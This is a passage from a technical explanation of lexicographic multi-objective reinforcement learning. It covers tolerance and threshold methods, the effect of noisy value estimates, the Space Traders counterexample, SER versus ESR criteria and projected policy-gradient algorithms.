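The strict order selects A on the first objective. With the tolerance, both actions pass the first filter, but the second filter removes A because it is 0.02 worse on Q₂. The agent takes B and loses 1,100 on the third objective for a gain of 0.02 on the second. The policy may also keep switching between actions if two Q-values differ by exactly η, though Skalse and colleagues think this is unlikely. Noisy estimates favour larger tolerances, so these weaker guarantees matter more in practice. The same paper also gives a policy-gradient method that applies the slack to the whole policy instead of to each state.

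### When the worst step matters

So far every objective has been a sum of rewards over time. Some risks depend more on the worst moment, such as when a robot passes through the narrowest gap on its route. Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs*, extend lexicographic value iteration to rankings that contain both kinds of objective. In December 2025 they showed that the worst-step objective needs a larger state.

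The ordinary Bellman equation fails here because an average can hide a bad outcome. Suppose the next step costs 20, and the worst step after it will cost 10 or 30 with equal probability. The worst step of the trip then costs 20 or 30, which averages 25. A table that stores only the average worst future cost, 20, would take the larger of that and the current cost, also 20, and predict 20.

Zhang and colleagues add the highest cost so far, λ, to the state, much as an agent with a threshold tracks its past reward. This takes less memory than a running total, since λ can only be zero, its starting value, or one of the step costs.

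However, the new objective can favor never reaching the goal. Once λ is 30, further steps that cost 30 or less add nothing to the objective, so if every route to the goal includes a step that costs 90, the agent does better by circling forever. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the trip to H steps, add the number of remaining steps to the state, and impose a large penalty for running out of time. In one test, H was 200 and the penalty was a million, so a one-in-a-million chance of failing to arrive raised the expected cost by about 1. This puts a large weight in the top objective, even though the method is lexicographic.

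The filter then works as before, with a small tolerance η in each state. Over H steps, the losses can add up to as much as Hη. With 200 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, the loss on the first objective could reach 20, the same as an ordinary step in the tests.

Those tests took place in a grid world where the agent sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. Two gateways connect the halves of the grid, one costing 90 to enter and the other 30. Every other cell costs 20. In the first test, which had only the worst-step objective, the agent took the lower-cost gateway. It entered that cell five times, which did not worsen the objective once λ had reached 30. The second test added total cost as a lower objective and required the agent to visit certain cells in order while avoiding another. The agent again took the lower-cost gateway. Zhang and colleagues show one run of each test and no competing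 method, so the results illustrate how the method works but not how well it performs.

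## Random outcomes, sensitive thresholds and noisy value estimates

An agent estimates its Q-values from experience, so they always contain some error. Small errors do little harm with a single reward, because they only make the agent confuse actions whose true values are nearly equal. But when objectives are ranked, a tiny error in the estimates for the first objective can determine which action the agent chooses, even if the actions differ greatly on the second.

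### How noise breaks ties

Suppose two routes to the office both have a true collision risk of 0.1%, but one takes 6 minutes and the other 12. After a robot makes 10,000 trips on each, the collision counts are equal only about 9% of the time, so a strict order that compares collision counts before travel time picks the 12-minute route about 45% of the time.

More experience makes ties even rarer. After a million trips on each route, the estimates are ten times as accurate, but the two counts match less than 1% of the time. Under the strict order, any difference between the estimates settles the choice, so the robot almost never compares travel times.

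Noise also favours unfamiliar actions. A route with a collision risk of 0.1% has no collisions in its first 100 trips about 90% of the time. A strict safety-first agent then prefers it to a route with 5 collisions in 10,000 trips, although the second route is twice as safe. An agent that keeps learning will eventually correct the mistake, after some collisions, but one that learns only from recorded data will not.

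A tolerance η can restore the tie, but it has to be wide enough to cover the noise. After 10,000 trips on each route, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.045 percentage points, so the tolerance must be about 0.09 points to keep both routes 95% of the time. A third route that takes 4 minutes and has a collision risk of 0.19% would then pass the filter about half the time, and the robot would take it, nearly doubling its risk. A tolerance a tenth as wide would need a hundred times as many trips, because noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of trips. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem in their convergence proof by assuming a tolerance below the smallest gap between actions, but designers rarely know that gap.

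A threshold makes the choice less sensitive to noise if the true values are far from the threshold. With τ₁ = −0.01, the two routes tie unless the robot overestimates a 0.1% risk by 0.9 percentage points, which is about 28 standard deviations after 10,000 trips. For a route with a 0.95% risk, however, the estimate after the same number of trips is on the wrong side of the threshold about 30% of the time.

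### Space Traders

*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced Space Traders, a small task in which several values lie close to a threshold. A ship carries goods from its home planet A to planet B and returns with the payment. On each leg, the agent chooses one of three paths, and a failure ends the mission. The indirect path is slow but always safe, the direct path is shorter but exposed to pirates, and the teleporter takes no time but fails more often.

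| Leg | Path | Chance of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Indirect | 100% | 12 | – | 12 |
| A to B | Direct | 90% | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| A to B | Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to A | Indirect | 100% | 10 | – | 10 |
| B to A | Direct | 90% | 8 | 7 | 7.9 |
| B to A | Teleport | 85% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first objective gives a reward of 1 if the ship gets home and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability of success. The second objective is to save time. The ship can take one of three paths on each of two legs, which gives nine deterministic policies. The two letters in a policy's name stand for its outward and return paths, so DI takes the direct path out and the indirect path back.

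| Policy | Probability of success | Average time | Thresholds that select it |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 1.00 | 22 | above 0.90 |
| ID | 0.90 | 19.9 | none |
| DI | 0.90 | 14.5 | above 0.85, up to 0.90 |
| IT | 0.85 | 12 | none |
| TI | 0.85 | 8.5 | above 0.765, up to 0.85 |
| DD | 0.81 | 12.61 | none |
| DT | 0.765 | 5.5 | above 0.7225, up to 0.765 |
| TD | 0.765 | 6.715 | none |
| TT | 0.7225 | 0 | up to 0.7225 |

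DI takes 14.5 units of time on average because the outward leg takes 5.5 and the 90% of ships that reach B spend another 10. Vamplew and colleagues set the threshold at τ = 0.88, which II, ID and DI all meet. DI is the quickest of the three, so the agent should learn it.

### Small changes in the threshold

The last column of the table shows how much the result depends on the threshold. With τ = 0.72, the right policy is TT, which teleports both ways, takes no time and loses more than a quarter of the ships. With τ = 0.85 it is TI, which takes 8.5 units of time, with τ = 0.88 it is DI, which takes 14.5, and with τ = 0.91 it is II, which takes 22. Raising the threshold from 0.86 to 0.90 does not change the policy, but raising it from 0.90 to 0.901 adds 7.5 units of time to the average mission.

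A designer who would be happy with "about 90%" probably doesn't mean to choose between these results, but has to set an exact threshold, which determines the choice. Weights have a similar problem, since a small change in them may also have no effect or a large one. Qiu and colleagues add that thresholds depend on the reward scale, so setting them takes prior knowledge and repeated tuning. They say this makes existing lexicographic methods sensitive and less practical.

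The jumps come partly from requiring a deterministic policy. If the owner allows the agent to pick a policy at random before each mission, it can use TI on 80% of missions and II on the rest. This succeeds exactly 88% of the time and takes 11.2 units on average, quicker than DI. Between success rates of 0.85 and 1, each extra percentage point then adds 0.9 units to the average time, with no jumps.

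### Average results and single results

A threshold can apply to the average trip or to each trip separately, and the designer has to decide which. Let G be the list of total rewards from one trip and u a function that scores such a list. The two usual criteria are:

- Scalarised expected return (SER), u(E[G]), which averages the trips and then scores the average.
- Expected scalarised return (ESR), E[u(G)], which scores each trip and then averages the scores.

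SER and ESR always agree under a weighted sum, but they can disagree under a threshold. Suppose a route takes 6 or 14 minutes with equal probability and the limit is 10 minutes. The average is 10 minutes, so the route meets the threshold under SER. Under ESR, the 6-minute trip counts as 10 minutes and the 14-minute trip as 14, so the average is 12 minutes and the route misses the threshold. SER suits a company that makes thousands of deliveries. Vamplew and colleagues give medical treatment as an example for ESR, because a patient goes through it once and cares about that one outcome.

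As with the robot's parcels, the exact value of a per-trip threshold doesn't matter when a trip can only succeed or fail. In Space Traders, ESR therefore selects II, the policy that never fails, for any threshold between 0 and 1. The owner's willingness to lose up to 12% of ships makes sense only under SER.

Vamplew and colleagues built another task to show how far the criteria can diverge. The first step gives a reward of 1 or 3 on the first objective, with equal probability. The agent then chooses among five actions, where those with higher rewards on the first objective have lower rewards on the second. The threshold for the total reward on the first objective is 4.4.

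| What the agent is to achieve | Behaviour | Average on the two objectives |
|---|---|---|
| ESR | After a 1, it takes the action that pays most on the first objective. After a 3, it takes the one that pays most on the second. | 4.6 and 5 |
| SER, deterministic policy | It always takes the middle action, which pays 2.5 and 6. | 4.5 and 6 |
| SER, random choice allowed | It chooses between two actions with equal probability. | 4.4 and 7.5 |

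The deterministic SER agent misses the threshold on half of its trips, when the first step gives a reward of 1 and the total is 3.5. To find this policy, the agent must add up the expected reward of each past step rather than the reward it received. The expected first reward is always 2, so the agent's later choice does not depend on the first reward it receives. An ESR agent must add up the rewards it received.

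Mertens, Alegre and colleagues argued in *It's a matter of timescale* (August 2026) that one criterion may not be enough. They add a third criterion, which scores the reward at each step before summing the scores. It suits harms that happen in a single moment, such as a car hitting an obstacle, since many gentle bumps do not add up to one violent crash. Their example is a company that assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances. A worker can be harmed by a high dose in one day, a high total over a month, or a high average over years.

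The daily and monthly criteria can conflict even in the simplified numbers used by Mertens and colleagues, where harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 a day and around 400 a month. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker takes in about 17.5 a day, well below the daily level, but 525 over a 30-day month. The least skilled worker would take in 56 a day and 1,680 over the month. Scoring only single days therefore keeps the most skilled worker on the task, but scoring only monthly totals favours keeping the least skilled worker there all month. This is because harm levels off at high doses, so 1,680 counts as little worse than 525, and the other two workers then stay further below 400 on the milder tasks. Mertens and colleagues conclude that an agent should optimise for all the timescales at once, and that the field has no established method for this.

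### Why Q-learning chooses ID

Thresholded Q-learning does not find DI in Space Traders, although the table shows that DI is best. The algorithm chooses an action in each state separately, starting from what it knows about the last step.

At planet B, the agent has three ways home. The teleporter has a 0.85 chance of success, which misses the threshold. The direct path (0.90) and the indirect path (1.00) both meet it, and the agent takes the direct path because it is quicker. Given this choice, the outward paths lead to ID, DD and TD, with success probabilities of 0.90, 0.81 and 0.765. Only ID meets the threshold, so the agent learns ID, which succeeds as often as DI but takes 5.4 units longer.

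To learn DI, the agent would have to act more cautiously at B to make up for the ships lost on the way there, but a ship's own history at B contains no information about those losses. Adding the reward so far to the state solves the problem in Deep Sea Treasure but doesn't help here, because every path to B gives a reward of 0 on the first objective. The right action at B depends on how often other missions fail, as it did for the robot whose other parcels went by an unreliable lift.

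### Attempts to repair it

Ding and colleagues tested how often several methods find the right policy in Space Traders and two variants of it. Each test had 20 runs of 20,000 missions, with a learning rate α of 0.01. They repeated each test with a learning rate that fell steadily to zero, which reduces the noise in the estimates.

The baseline was Q-learning with thresholds and with the expected reward so far added to the state. With a constant learning rate, it ended with the correct policy, DI, in only 1 of 20 runs. It ended with ID in 13 runs, II in 4, and IT, which misses the threshold, in 2. With a falling learning rate, which reduced the noise, it ended with ID in all 20 runs, so the one success with the constant rate was an accident.

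They then changed the rewards so that a failure gives −1 on the first objective instead of 0. A success rate of 88% then corresponds to a threshold of 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. The direct path out now has an average immediate reward of −0.1, so the agent's accumulated reward at B reflects the risk it has taken. Adding −0.1 lowers the first-objective values of the indirect, direct and teleport paths home from 1, 0.8 and 0.7 to 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. Only the indirect path meets the threshold, and with a falling learning rate the agent learned DI in all 20 runs.

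This repair depends on the task's layout. In one variant, Ding and colleagues added a state between the choice of the direct path and the point where the ship may be lost. The penalty then comes one step after the choice, so the expected reward so far is again 0 at B, and the agent learned ID in all 20 runs. A designer might find another reward for this layout, but would have to know where the risks are.

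Their next method, Multi-objective Stochastic State Q-learning (MOSS), keeps statistics on whole missions. For each state s, it estimates the probability p that a mission reaches s, the average reward P collected before s, and the average total Ē of missions that never reach s. It then scores an action by its effect on all missions:

U(a) = p · (P + Q(s, a)) + (1 − p) · Ē

If the ship always takes the direct path out, it reaches B on 90% of missions and fails after 1 unit of time on the rest. Returning by the indirect path then scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 on success and 0.9 × (−6 − 10) + 0.1 × (−1) = −14.5 on time. These match DI's values in the table. Returning by the direct path scores 0.81 on success, which is below the threshold. MOSS learned DI in all 20 runs with a falling learning rate.

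But it also learned DI in all 20 runs of a variant where DI is wrong. In this variant, the direct path saves more time on the return leg than on the outward leg, so ID takes 15.5 units and DI takes 18.7. Every ship following ID reaches B, so p should be 1, but the statistics include exploratory missions, some of which end before B. Once more than about 2.2% of missions end early, the direct return scores less than 0.88 and the agent rules it out. Of the remaining policies, DI is the quickest that meets the threshold. Ding and colleagues also tried collecting the statistics in a separate phase without exploration, but this did not solve the problem either.

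In their last method, the agent selects one of the nine policies before each mission and follows it to the end, rather than choosing an action in each state. It learns only the average result of each policy. With a falling learning rate, the agent found the right policy in 59 of 60 runs across the three versions of the task. The table shows the number of successful runs out of 20 for each test.

| Method | Version of the task | Right policy | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
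|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Original | DI | 1 | 0 |
| New rewards | Original layout | DI | 10 | 20 |
| New rewards | Extra state | DI | 0 | 0 |
| MOSS | Original | DI | 15 | 20 |
| MOSS | Times changed | ID | 0 | 0 |
| Choice among whole policies | Original | DI | 14 | 20 |
| Choice among whole policies | Times changed | ID | 13 | 19 |
| Choice among whole policies | Extra state | DI | 10 | 20 |

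Choosing among whole policies works only in tiny tasks, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. But the method is useful for diagnosis, because it removes the state-by-state choice and leaves noise as the only source of failure. With a constant learning rate, noise caused 23 failures in 60 runs.

Space Traders is a counterexample rather than a typical task, and Ding and colleagues say the field needs larger benchmarks with more randomness. They suspect that researchers overlooked these problems partly because early benchmarks had so little randomness. Three of the four tasks in the first widely used set were fully deterministic. Ding and colleagues also expect noise to be a bigger problem for neural networks, which add errors of their own.

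### How far the estimates wander

A simplified calculation shows where those 23 failures come from. Suppose the agent estimates DI's probability of success with the usual update, which moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards each new outcome, 1 or 0. If outcomes have variance σ² and the estimate has variance V, the next estimate has variance (1 − α)² · V + α² · σ². After long training V stops changing, and solving for it gives

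V = α / (2 − α) · σ²

With α = 0.01, V is σ²/199, so even after 20,000 missions the estimate is about as accurate as an average of 199. For a 90% chance of success, σ² is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.021. DI's true value is only 0.02 above the threshold, so its estimate falls below it about 17% of the time.

The estimates for the quicker policies can err in the other direction. TI and IT each have a true success probability of 0.85, but their estimates rise above the 0.88 threshold about 12% of the time. DD's true probability is 0.81, and its estimate rises above the threshold about 0.6% of the time. The agent chooses DI only when DI's estimate is above the threshold and the other three are below it. If the errors were independent, that would happen about 64% of the time. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, the agent chose the right policy in 37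 of 60 runs, or 62%. The close match may be partly luck, because the calculation assumes that the agent tries every policy often. Noisy estimates do explain why DD, the least desirable policy, briefly became the agent's preferred policy twice in one of their runs, after several unlikely successes.

A smaller learning rate reduces the error but slows learning. To keep DI's estimate on the right side of the threshold 99% of the time, α would have to be about 0.0016, roughly equivalent to averaging 1,200 missions. Rare events can require many more samples. For a route with a 0.9% collision risk and a 1% limit, the robot would need to average about 36,000 trips to place it on the correct side of the limit 98% of the time.

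Even a simple average of sampled rewards can put an action on the wrong side of a threshold. In the five-action task, the middle action's expected total is 4.5, and the threshold is 4.4. In one of 20 runs, the first step's reward averaged 1.891 over 1,000 training episodes, instead of the expected 2. This lowered the middle action's estimated total to 4.391, so the agent learned to take a different action, which scores 5 on the second objective instead of 6.

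Vamplew and colleagues also found that estimates wrongly below the threshold take longer to correct than estimates wrongly above it. If a bad action's estimate rises above the threshold, the agent takes the action, sees it fail and corrects the estimate. If a good action's estimate falls below the threshold, the agent stops taking it and gets little new evidence. In one run, the share of direct returns from B collapsed after about 13,500 missions. By then the agent explored too rarely to find out that the path was acceptable, and it finished with policy II.

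With a threshold, the size of the loss has little to do with the size of the estimation error. An error of 0.021 in DI's estimate can make the agent spend 7.5 extra units of time on every mission, and in general the loss has no upper limit. Ding and colleagues point out that when an error makes an ordinary Q-learner prefer the wrong action, the loss is no larger than the error itself. The same is true of a weighted sum.

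### Averages that describe no actual outcome

Even perfectly accurate Q-values can mislead an agent under ESR, because a Q-value is an average and the agent needs the score of each outcome. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, call this value function interference. In their three-objective example, the score is twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. One action returns (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both outcomes score 14 − 5 = 9. The other action always returns (8, −3, −3), which scores 16 − 9 = 7. The first action's Q-value is the average (7, −3, −3), which scores only 14 − 9 = 5, so an agent that scores Q-values chooses the second action even though the first is better.

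The first action is better, but the table stores its average outcome, (7, −3, −3), which scores only 5, so the agent prefers the second action. With learning rates of 0.7 or less, all but one of the test runs ended with the wrong action. Only very high learning rates worked, because they keep the table entry close to the latest outcome instead of the average. Such rates would make the estimates far too noisy in most random tasks.

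Interference can happen even in a deterministic environment. In a second task, the agent first moves to state B or state C. In B, it can choose between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), and in C the better choice gives (8, −3, −3). Both actions in B score 9, so the agent should go there. Q-learning usually breaks ties at random, so its estimate of the value of going to B drifts towards the average, (7, −3, −3), which scores only 5. The agent then goes to C and scores 7. This can't happen with a weighted sum, because the average of two equally good outcomes is just as good as either one.

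Vamplew and colleagues tried always breaking ties in favour of the same action. Across a wide range of settings, this prevented almost 1,500 wrong results, close to 30% of all runs, but many remained. They think the others happen because the action the agent rates best changes while its estimates are still settling. Making one of the two tied actions worse by only 0.0001 on the first objective prevented nearly all the failures.

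Thresholds create many ties because they treat all values above τ as equal. Under a 1% limit on collision risk, two routes with risks of 0.2% and 0.8% and the same travel time are equally good. If an agent alternates between them, the values it learns for earlier states match neither route. The agent can avoid this by breaking ties with the unclipped safety values, so that it always takes the safer route. Noise makes interference worse, because an estimate that keeps crossing a threshold keeps changing the agent's choice of action, and each change disturbs the values of earlier states.

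### Overestimated values

Q-learning also tends to overestimate action values, because its target uses the highest of several estimates, which is often one whose error happens to be positive. In a task with one reward, this may be harmless, since the ranking of the actions stays the same if every value is too high by the same amount. But overestimating a thresholded objective by ε has the same effect as lowering the threshold by ε, so actions that fall short of it by up to ε appear to meet it. If the objective is safety, unsafe actions can then pass as safe.

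Vamplew and colleagues tested how noisy value estimates affect choices in a version of Deep Sea Treasure, treating its ten best trips as separate options. The agent did no learning and chose using the true values plus an error of up to 5. They ran 1,000 trials with different preferences for each of three methods: a weighted sum, a time threshold, and the Chebyshev distance, which scores a result by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point.

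When every value was too high by the same amount, the weighted sum made no mistakes. The thresholded agent made many even with small errors and chose wrongly almost every time with large ones. The Chebyshev distance fell in between. In one case with a time limit of 13 steps, an overestimate of 2.5 made a 14-step trip seem to take 11.5 steps, which moved it from eighth place to first. When the errors differed between trips, the weighted sum also made mistakes, but far fewer than the thresholded agent.

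Suppose the time limit in the original Deep Sea Treasure is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20 steps. The submarine goes to the wrong treasure whenever the next longer trip exceeds the limit by no more than the overestimate. This happens for 4.5% of limits with an overestimate of 0.1 steps, and for 45% with an overestimate of one step. A designer who knew the size of the error could cancel it by raising the threshold by the same amount, but the size usually varies between states and changes during training.

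### Possible remedies

One remedy for interference is distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the probability of each possible total reward instead of storing only an average. In the example with three objectives, the agent would learn that the first action leads to (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with probability ½ each, and would correctly score it at ½ · 9 + ½ · 9 = 9. Ding and colleagues suggest that the extra information might also help with noise and with SER, but they did not test this. Distributional learning alone would not be enough in Space Traders, because the distribution of results from planet B still contains no information about the ships that never arrived.

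Another approach turns the task back into one with a single reward. After each step, the agent receives the change in the score of its total so far, u(Pₜ₊₁) − u(Pₜ). Over a trip, these rewards add up to the score of the final total, apart from a constant, so ordinary Q-learning maximises ESR directly, with no vectors to average. Vamplew and colleagues, who credit the approach to work published in 2023, expect it to make overestimation less harmful too. But the agent can no longer learn policies for many preferences at once, and its values no longer show which objective drove a decision.

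For SER, Ding and colleagues cite Vincent's 2024 K-learning, whose values depend on the agent's entire path rather than only its current state. It finds the right policy in Space Traders in most runs, but the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of states. Ding and colleagues also suggest having the agent commit to a whole policy, as in their last experiment, but letting it switch in states where the next step is not random. This could make larger tasks manageable if only some of their steps are random. It would change nothing in Space Traders, where the steps from both planets are random.

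## Policy-gradient methods that respect an order

Policy-gradient methods adjust the whole policy instead of choosing an action separately in each state. The policy depends on a list of numbers θ, usually the weights of a neural network that gives each action a probability. The agent changes θ in small steps that raise its expected return from the start, J(θ):

θ ← θ + β · ∇J(θ)

The gradient ∇J(θ) is the direction in which J rises fastest, and the step size β sets how far each update moves θ. REINFORCE, the simplest of these methods, estimates the gradient from complete episodes, raising or lowering the probability of each action according to the return that followed it.

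Policy-gradient methods avoid a main cause of failure in thresholded Q-learning. At planet B in Space Traders, the Q-learning agent had to judge whether a path home was safe enough without any record of the ships lost on the way out. A policy-gradient agent compares J₁ with its threshold for the policy as a whole, so it accounts for those losses. It can also represent stochastic policies, one of which met the same threshold in less time than the best deterministic policy. Because the method never compares all the actions in a state, it suits continuous actions such as a steering angle.

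Many policy-gradient methods also learn a critic, a value estimate that makes the gradient less noisy. The critic relies on a Bellman equation, V(s) = E[r + γ · V(s′)], but only for the agent's current policy. This equation contains no maximum, so it holds for each objective separately, however the designer ranks them.

### Lagrange multipliers

With two objectives, Skalse and colleagues want the policy that maximizes J₂ among those that keep J₁ within a slack δ of the best level found, k₁:

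maximize J₂(θ) subject to J₁(θ) ≥ k₁ − δ

A Lagrange multiplier λ is a number, never negative, that turns such a constraint into a penalty. The combined function is the Lagrangian:

L(θ, λ) = J₂(θ) + λ · (J₁(θ) − k₁ + δ)

The agent adjusts θ to raise L and λ to lower it. When the policy violates the constraint, the bracket is negative, so λ rises and safety gets more weight. When the policy satisfies the constraint by a margin, λ falls towards zero.

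For the delivery robot, λ is the penalty, in minutes, for each collision. Suppose the robot starts from the service hallway (0.1%, 12 minutes) and sends a share x of its trips through the slow corridor (0.5%, 6 minutes). This adds 0.004x to its collision risk and saves 6x minutes, so the corridor is worth using only if λ is below 6/0.004 = 1,500. The same value is the collision penalty above which a weighted sum selects the hallway, but here the algorithm searches for it instead of leaving the designer to guess. A slack of δ = 0.001 lets the robot use the corridor on a quarter of trips, which cuts the average time to 10.5 minutes.

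### Learning at separate speeds

The agent could train on J₁ until it stops improving, fix k₁, and only then train on J₂. Skalse and colleagues note that this is correct but can be slow and need many samples. Their algorithm trains on everything at once, with step sizes that shrink at different rates. The step size β₁ for the first objective shrinks slowest, the multiplier's step size ρ shrinks faster, and the step size β₂ for the second objective shrinks fastest. While J₁ is settling, λ and the pull of J₂ barely change. By the time J₂ has much effect on the policy, J₁ and λ have had time to adjust. The updates are

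θ ← θ + β₁ · ∇J₁ + β₂ · (∇J₂ + λ · ∇J₁)

λ ← max(0, λ + ρ · (k₁ − δ − J₁))

Collecting the terms in the first line gives

θ ← θ + (β₁ + λβ₂) · ∇J₁ + β₂ · ∇J₂

Each update therefore follows an ordinary weighted sum, in which the first objective's weight relative to the second's is

W = β₁/β₂ + λ

The step-size conditions require ρ/β₁ and β₂/ρ to shrink to zero. Their product, β₂/β₁, then also shrinks to zero, so W grows without bound.

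This growth produces the strict order. The designer rarely knows how large a weight a particular building needs, but a weight that keeps growing eventually becomes large enough. The second objective keeps some influence because ∇J₁ is zero among policies that tie for the best J₁, so the weight has no effect there. The step sizes β₂ must also add up to infinity so that J₂ can still move the policy any distance.

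The ratio β₁/β₂ can grow very slowly. With β₁ = t^−0.6 and β₂ = t^−0.9 after t updates, it is only 63 after a million updates and passes 1,500 after about 39 billion, so in practice λ has to supply most of the weight.

With more objectives, each has its own step size, and the combined update is still a weighted sum. Skalse and colleagues apply the scheme to two standard algorithms. Advantage actor–critic (A2C) uses a critic to judge whether an action did better than expected, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also penalises updates that change the policy too much at once. The ranked versions are called Lexicographic A2C and Lexicographic PPO.

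### What the convergence theorem requires

The theorem extends a guarantee for one reward to several. If the base algorithm reaches an optimal policy for a single reward, up to some error, the lexicographic version reaches a lexicographically optimal one, also up to some error. If the base algorithm finds only a local optimum, the lexicographic version does too, meaning its policy is better than all nearby policies but perhaps not the best. The errors depend on how well the networks can represent policies and values.

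Lexicographic A2C has only a local guarantee. The guarantee requires finitely many states and actions, a critic that is linear in a fixed set of features, and every state to be reachable from every other under every policy. The delivery robot meets the last condition only if each delivery leads to the next. Lexicographic PPO has a global guarantee, but it requires critics that can represent the Q-values of every policy exactly, and the error vanishes only as the networks become infinitely wide. The networks in one experiment had 24 neurons per hidden layer.

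The theorem also assumes a slack δ that shrinks to zero. While δ is positive, some policy can satisfy the constraint with some margin, which the multiplier method requires (Slater's condition). In the limit the order is strict, so a robot that ranks safety first would stay in its loading bay to avoid any risk.

One step of the proof needs a repair. It requires every stationary point of the Lagrangian to be a maximum, which the paper infers from the same property of J₁ and J₂. But the sum of two single-peaked curves can have two peaks. The proof's conclusion still holds if the objectives share a discount factor, because the Lagrangian is then the return for the single reward r₂ + λr₁, apart from a constant, and a base algorithm that works for any single reward works for that one. The paper also allows different discount factors, which this argument doesn't cover.

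### Tests in three environments

Skalse and colleagues ran their algorithms on random tasks with 256 or 512 states and found that learning time grew sublinearly with the number of objectives. They also compared Lexicographic A2C and PPO with LDQN (a neural-network version of their value-based algorithm) and with three methods for constrained tasks (RCPO, AproPO and VaR_AC). They ran each method ten times in each environment. The lexicographic agents prioritized low cost over reward.

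In CartSafe, a cart balances a pole. The agent earns more reward the higher the pole stands and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. All the methods except VaR_AC learned fairly safe policies. Among these, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as agents that ignored the cost, although its cart sometimes left the safe region. Lexicographic A2C and PPO reduced the cost more and earned the least reward.

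GridNav is a large grid with a goal and some unsafe squares, where the agent moves in a random direction on 10% of steps. LDQN was the safest agent and earned no reward, because it mostly stayed near its starting square. The lexicographic versions of A2C and PPO reached the goal and earned the most reward, and were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC.

LDQN's apparent failure is the correct result under a strict order if every route to the goal carries some risk. The agents that reached the goal accepted a higher cost for more reward. LDQN's tolerance may also have contributed. Skalse and colleagues set it to 5% of the best Q-value, so it is zero wherever an action has no expected cost.

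In Intersection, the agent drives a car through dense traffic. It earns 10 for arriving and loses 1 for each collision. No method did noticeably better on collisions than an agent acting at random, but several learned to arrive more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, since the agent still improves on the lower objective when the higher one is too hard. Someone who ranked avoiding collisions first might disagree, because the car arrives more often without crashing noticeably less.

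The multiplier doesn't prevent any of these agents from colliding during training, because λ rises only after J₁ has fallen below the limit.

### Projecting gradients onto cones

Unlike the timescale method, Tercan and Prabhu's Lexicographic Projection Algorithm uses thresholds. It follows ∇J₁ until J₁ reaches its threshold τ₁, then follows ∇J₂ after removing any part that would lower J₁. If J₁ falls below τ₁ again, the algorithm goes back to ∇J₁.

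A simple way to protect J₁ is to allow only update directions within 90° of ∇J₁, which form a half-space. If ∇J₂ lies outside this half-space, the algorithm projects it onto the boundary, so that the new direction is perpendicular to ∇J₁. An infinitesimal step in that direction leaves J₁ unchanged, but a finite step changes it because the contours of J₁ curve.

Steps at a right angle to ∇J₁ can still lower J₁. Suppose J₁ is minus half the squared distance from a peak, and the agent is one unit away. If it takes a step of 0.1 at a right angle to ∇J₁, the squared distance rises from 1 to 1.01, by Pythagoras' theorem. After 100 such steps, each at a right angle to the gradient at that point, the squared distance is 2 and J₁ has fallen from −0.5 to −1. Tercan and Prabhu illustrate the problem with a step that lowers an objective from 0.5 to 0.4.

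They therefore narrow the half-space to a cone, which contains only directions within 90° − Δ of ∇J₁. If ∇J₂ is at an angle φ to ∇J₁ and lies outside the cone, the projection turns it onto the cone's edge and multiplies its length by sin(φ + Δ). For φ = 120° and Δ = 10°, the new direction is at 80° to ∇J₁ and has 77% of the original length, so each small step raises J₁ slightly. For a concave objective, their analysis implies that J₁ does not fall if the step is no longer than

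2 · sin Δ · ‖∇J₁‖ / L

where ‖∇J₁‖ is the length of the gradient and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. In the example above, both are 1 at the start, so a step of 0.1 requires Δ to be at least 2.9°. With Δ = 0, the bound is zero and no step is safe. The bound is also zero at the peak of J₁, where the gradient vanishes, so the method needs a threshold below the peak.

Tercan and Prabhu prove that, with several objectives, small enough steps raise the current objective without lowering any higher-priority one, until the current objective reaches its maximum or no direction lies inside all the cones. The proof assumes that all the objectives are concave, but the returns of a neural-network policy generally are not.

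The algorithm can also stop too early. It projects onto one cone after another, and a later projection can push the direction back out of an earlier cone. When this happens, the algorithm returns no direction, even if a usable one exists.

Qiu and colleagues avoid this with Dykstra's projection, which cycles through the constraints until it finds the closest direction that satisfies all of them. With one goal, the projection took 0.93 milliseconds, compared with 18 to 27 for general-purpose solvers, though the advantage disappeared at about 100 goals. But the method uses half-spaces, so the finite-step problem returns. Their convergence theorem limits the step size to 2 · gᵢ·d / (Lᵢ‖d‖²) for every objective i, where gᵢ is its gradient and d is the chosen direction. Whenever a projection changes the direction, d is perpendicular to some gᵢ, so the permitted step is zero.

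In October 2026, *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* applied a related idea to language models. A student model writes an answer, and a frozen specialist model corrects it token by token. The method picks the specialist for the highest-priority objective on which the answer falls short, and modifies the correction wherever it conflicts with the specialist for a higher-priority objective.

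### Results of the projection methods

Tercan and Prabhu combined their algorithm with REINFORCE. Lexicographic REINFORCE computes one gradient per objective after each episode and updates along the projected direction. They tested it on two mazes, counting a run as successful if its final policy met the objectives in 90% of 100 episodes.

In one maze, avoiding bad cells came first and arriving quickly came second, and 7 of 10 runs succeeded. In the other, reaching the goal came first and avoiding bad cells came second, the combination on which thresholded Q-learning fails. There, 4 of 10 runs succeeded after 4,000 training episodes. The method can therefore learn policies that the state-by-state filter misses, though not reliably.

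The fruit tree task has 32 fruits, so an agent that turns at random finds the right one about 3% of the time. Lexicographic REINFORCE learned to find the right fruit with a suitable Δ, but not with Δ = 0, which is the half-space projection that Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya used in 2008. The results were averaged over only three runs and varied a lot with Δ, which the designer has to choose by trial.

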